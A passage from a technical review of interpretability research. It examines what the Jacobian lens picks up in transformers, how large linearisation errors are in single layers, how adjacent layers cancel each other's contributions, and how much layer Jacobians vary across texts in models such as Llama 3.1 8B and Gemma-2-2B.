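The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token, and similar in different texts. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed the requested concept, perhaps because that concept stays relevant at every position. A strong effect that reverses from one text to another cancels out in the average. None of the three quantities depends on how much the activity varies along a direction, so lens directions can account for very little of the variance and still have large effects.

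Averaging over later positions keeps the zero-frequency part of the response, as a low-pass filter does. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this by multiplying the Jacobian for a distance of τ tokens by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, which selects responses that oscillate at frequency ω along the text. They suggest that high frequencies could reveal fast-changing information such as syntax. Here, frequency describes how the effect of one change varies over later tokens. The method does not give a gain for waves in the input, because the Jacobian still does not commute with shifts.

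They also reject Yan and colleagues' explanation that the lens approximates a regression map. The lens and regression matrices are equal for Gaussian inputs, but transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

The experiments testing the theory used two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Three hidden states moved around rings, and the tokens revealed them only some of the time, so the network had to remember them. When the states differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in order of persistence, as predicted. When they differed in how fast they rotated, it ranked the steadiest first in every training run for one layer and in all but one run for the other. The results were noisier when a token's meaning depended on the previous token. In that case, the lens also picked up other variables, and the state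 that should have had no context coherence had a good deal. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models. The formula for the three quantities is exact for any network, but whether it explains which concepts the lens finds in a large language model remains to be tested.

### Linearisation errors in transformer layers

Neither the lens experiments nor the theory measures how well a Jacobian predicts the effect of a change of a given size. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* includes such a measurement for single layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. If a is what the preceding layer added to the residual stream and b is the next layer's response, the error for a change of αa is

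error = |b(αa) − b(0) − αJa| / |b(αa) − b(0)|

Across 46 Jacobians, the error was consistently around 5% when α was between −0.1 and 0.1. This is far larger than Golden's 10⁻⁶ because it is the error in changes to the output, not in the output itself. It covers only one direction per Jacobian, and the error could be larger in others. Errors can also build up over several layers, as in the small transformer that Zhang and colleagues studied, where the sampled estimate rose about 13-fold between one linearised layer and three. The 5% therefore cannot serve as an error estimate for the Jacobian lens, which spans all the layers from the middle of a model to its end.

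The same study used the Jacobians to examine a pattern found in five of seven model families, in which each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. To find out which parts were undone, the researchers computed the eigenvalues of (J + Jᵀ)/2, the symmetric part of the Jacobian. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer's response cancels a small change along the corresponding eigenvector. Along the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5, so the layer cancelled some components and reinforced others. In layer pairs without the effect, the eigenvalues clustered near 0.

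The symmetric part omits any response at right angles to the change, so a change can still leave a trace when the eigenvalue is −1. Suppose J maps (1, 0) to (−1, −1) and (0, 1) to (1, −1). Both eigenvalues of its symmetric part are −1, but adding the change (1, 0) to its response (−1, −1) gives (0, −1), so the layer has replaced the change with one of equal size in another direction.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measured how much a layer's Jacobian varies from one text to another. They computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, considering only the last token's activity. They then scored the similarity of the leading output patterns, weighted by their singular values, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction and relative strength). For unrelated texts, the score reached about 0.8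 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For texts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

This score does not measure differences in the input patterns. If one Jacobian maps (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to zero, while another maps (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to zero, the score is 1 because their output patterns are the same, even though they respond to entirely different inputs. Jacobians with a score of 0.8 can therefore differ greatly, and one matrix per layer may approximate the layer poorly in some directions. The low scores in the middle layers are a particular concern for the Jacobian lens, which is most useful there, although the two studies used different models.

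Larger language models may be easier to approximate linearly in some respects. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that a 32-dimensional linear model reproduced almost perfectly how strongly GPT-2-large's final output responds to a change added at each layer. For a linear model of fixed size, the agreement improved as the language models grew. The result holds within a given context, on tasks such as detecting irony or toxicity. It covers only one sensitivity value per layer, and a small linear model can match those values without reproducing the rest of the language model's behaviour.
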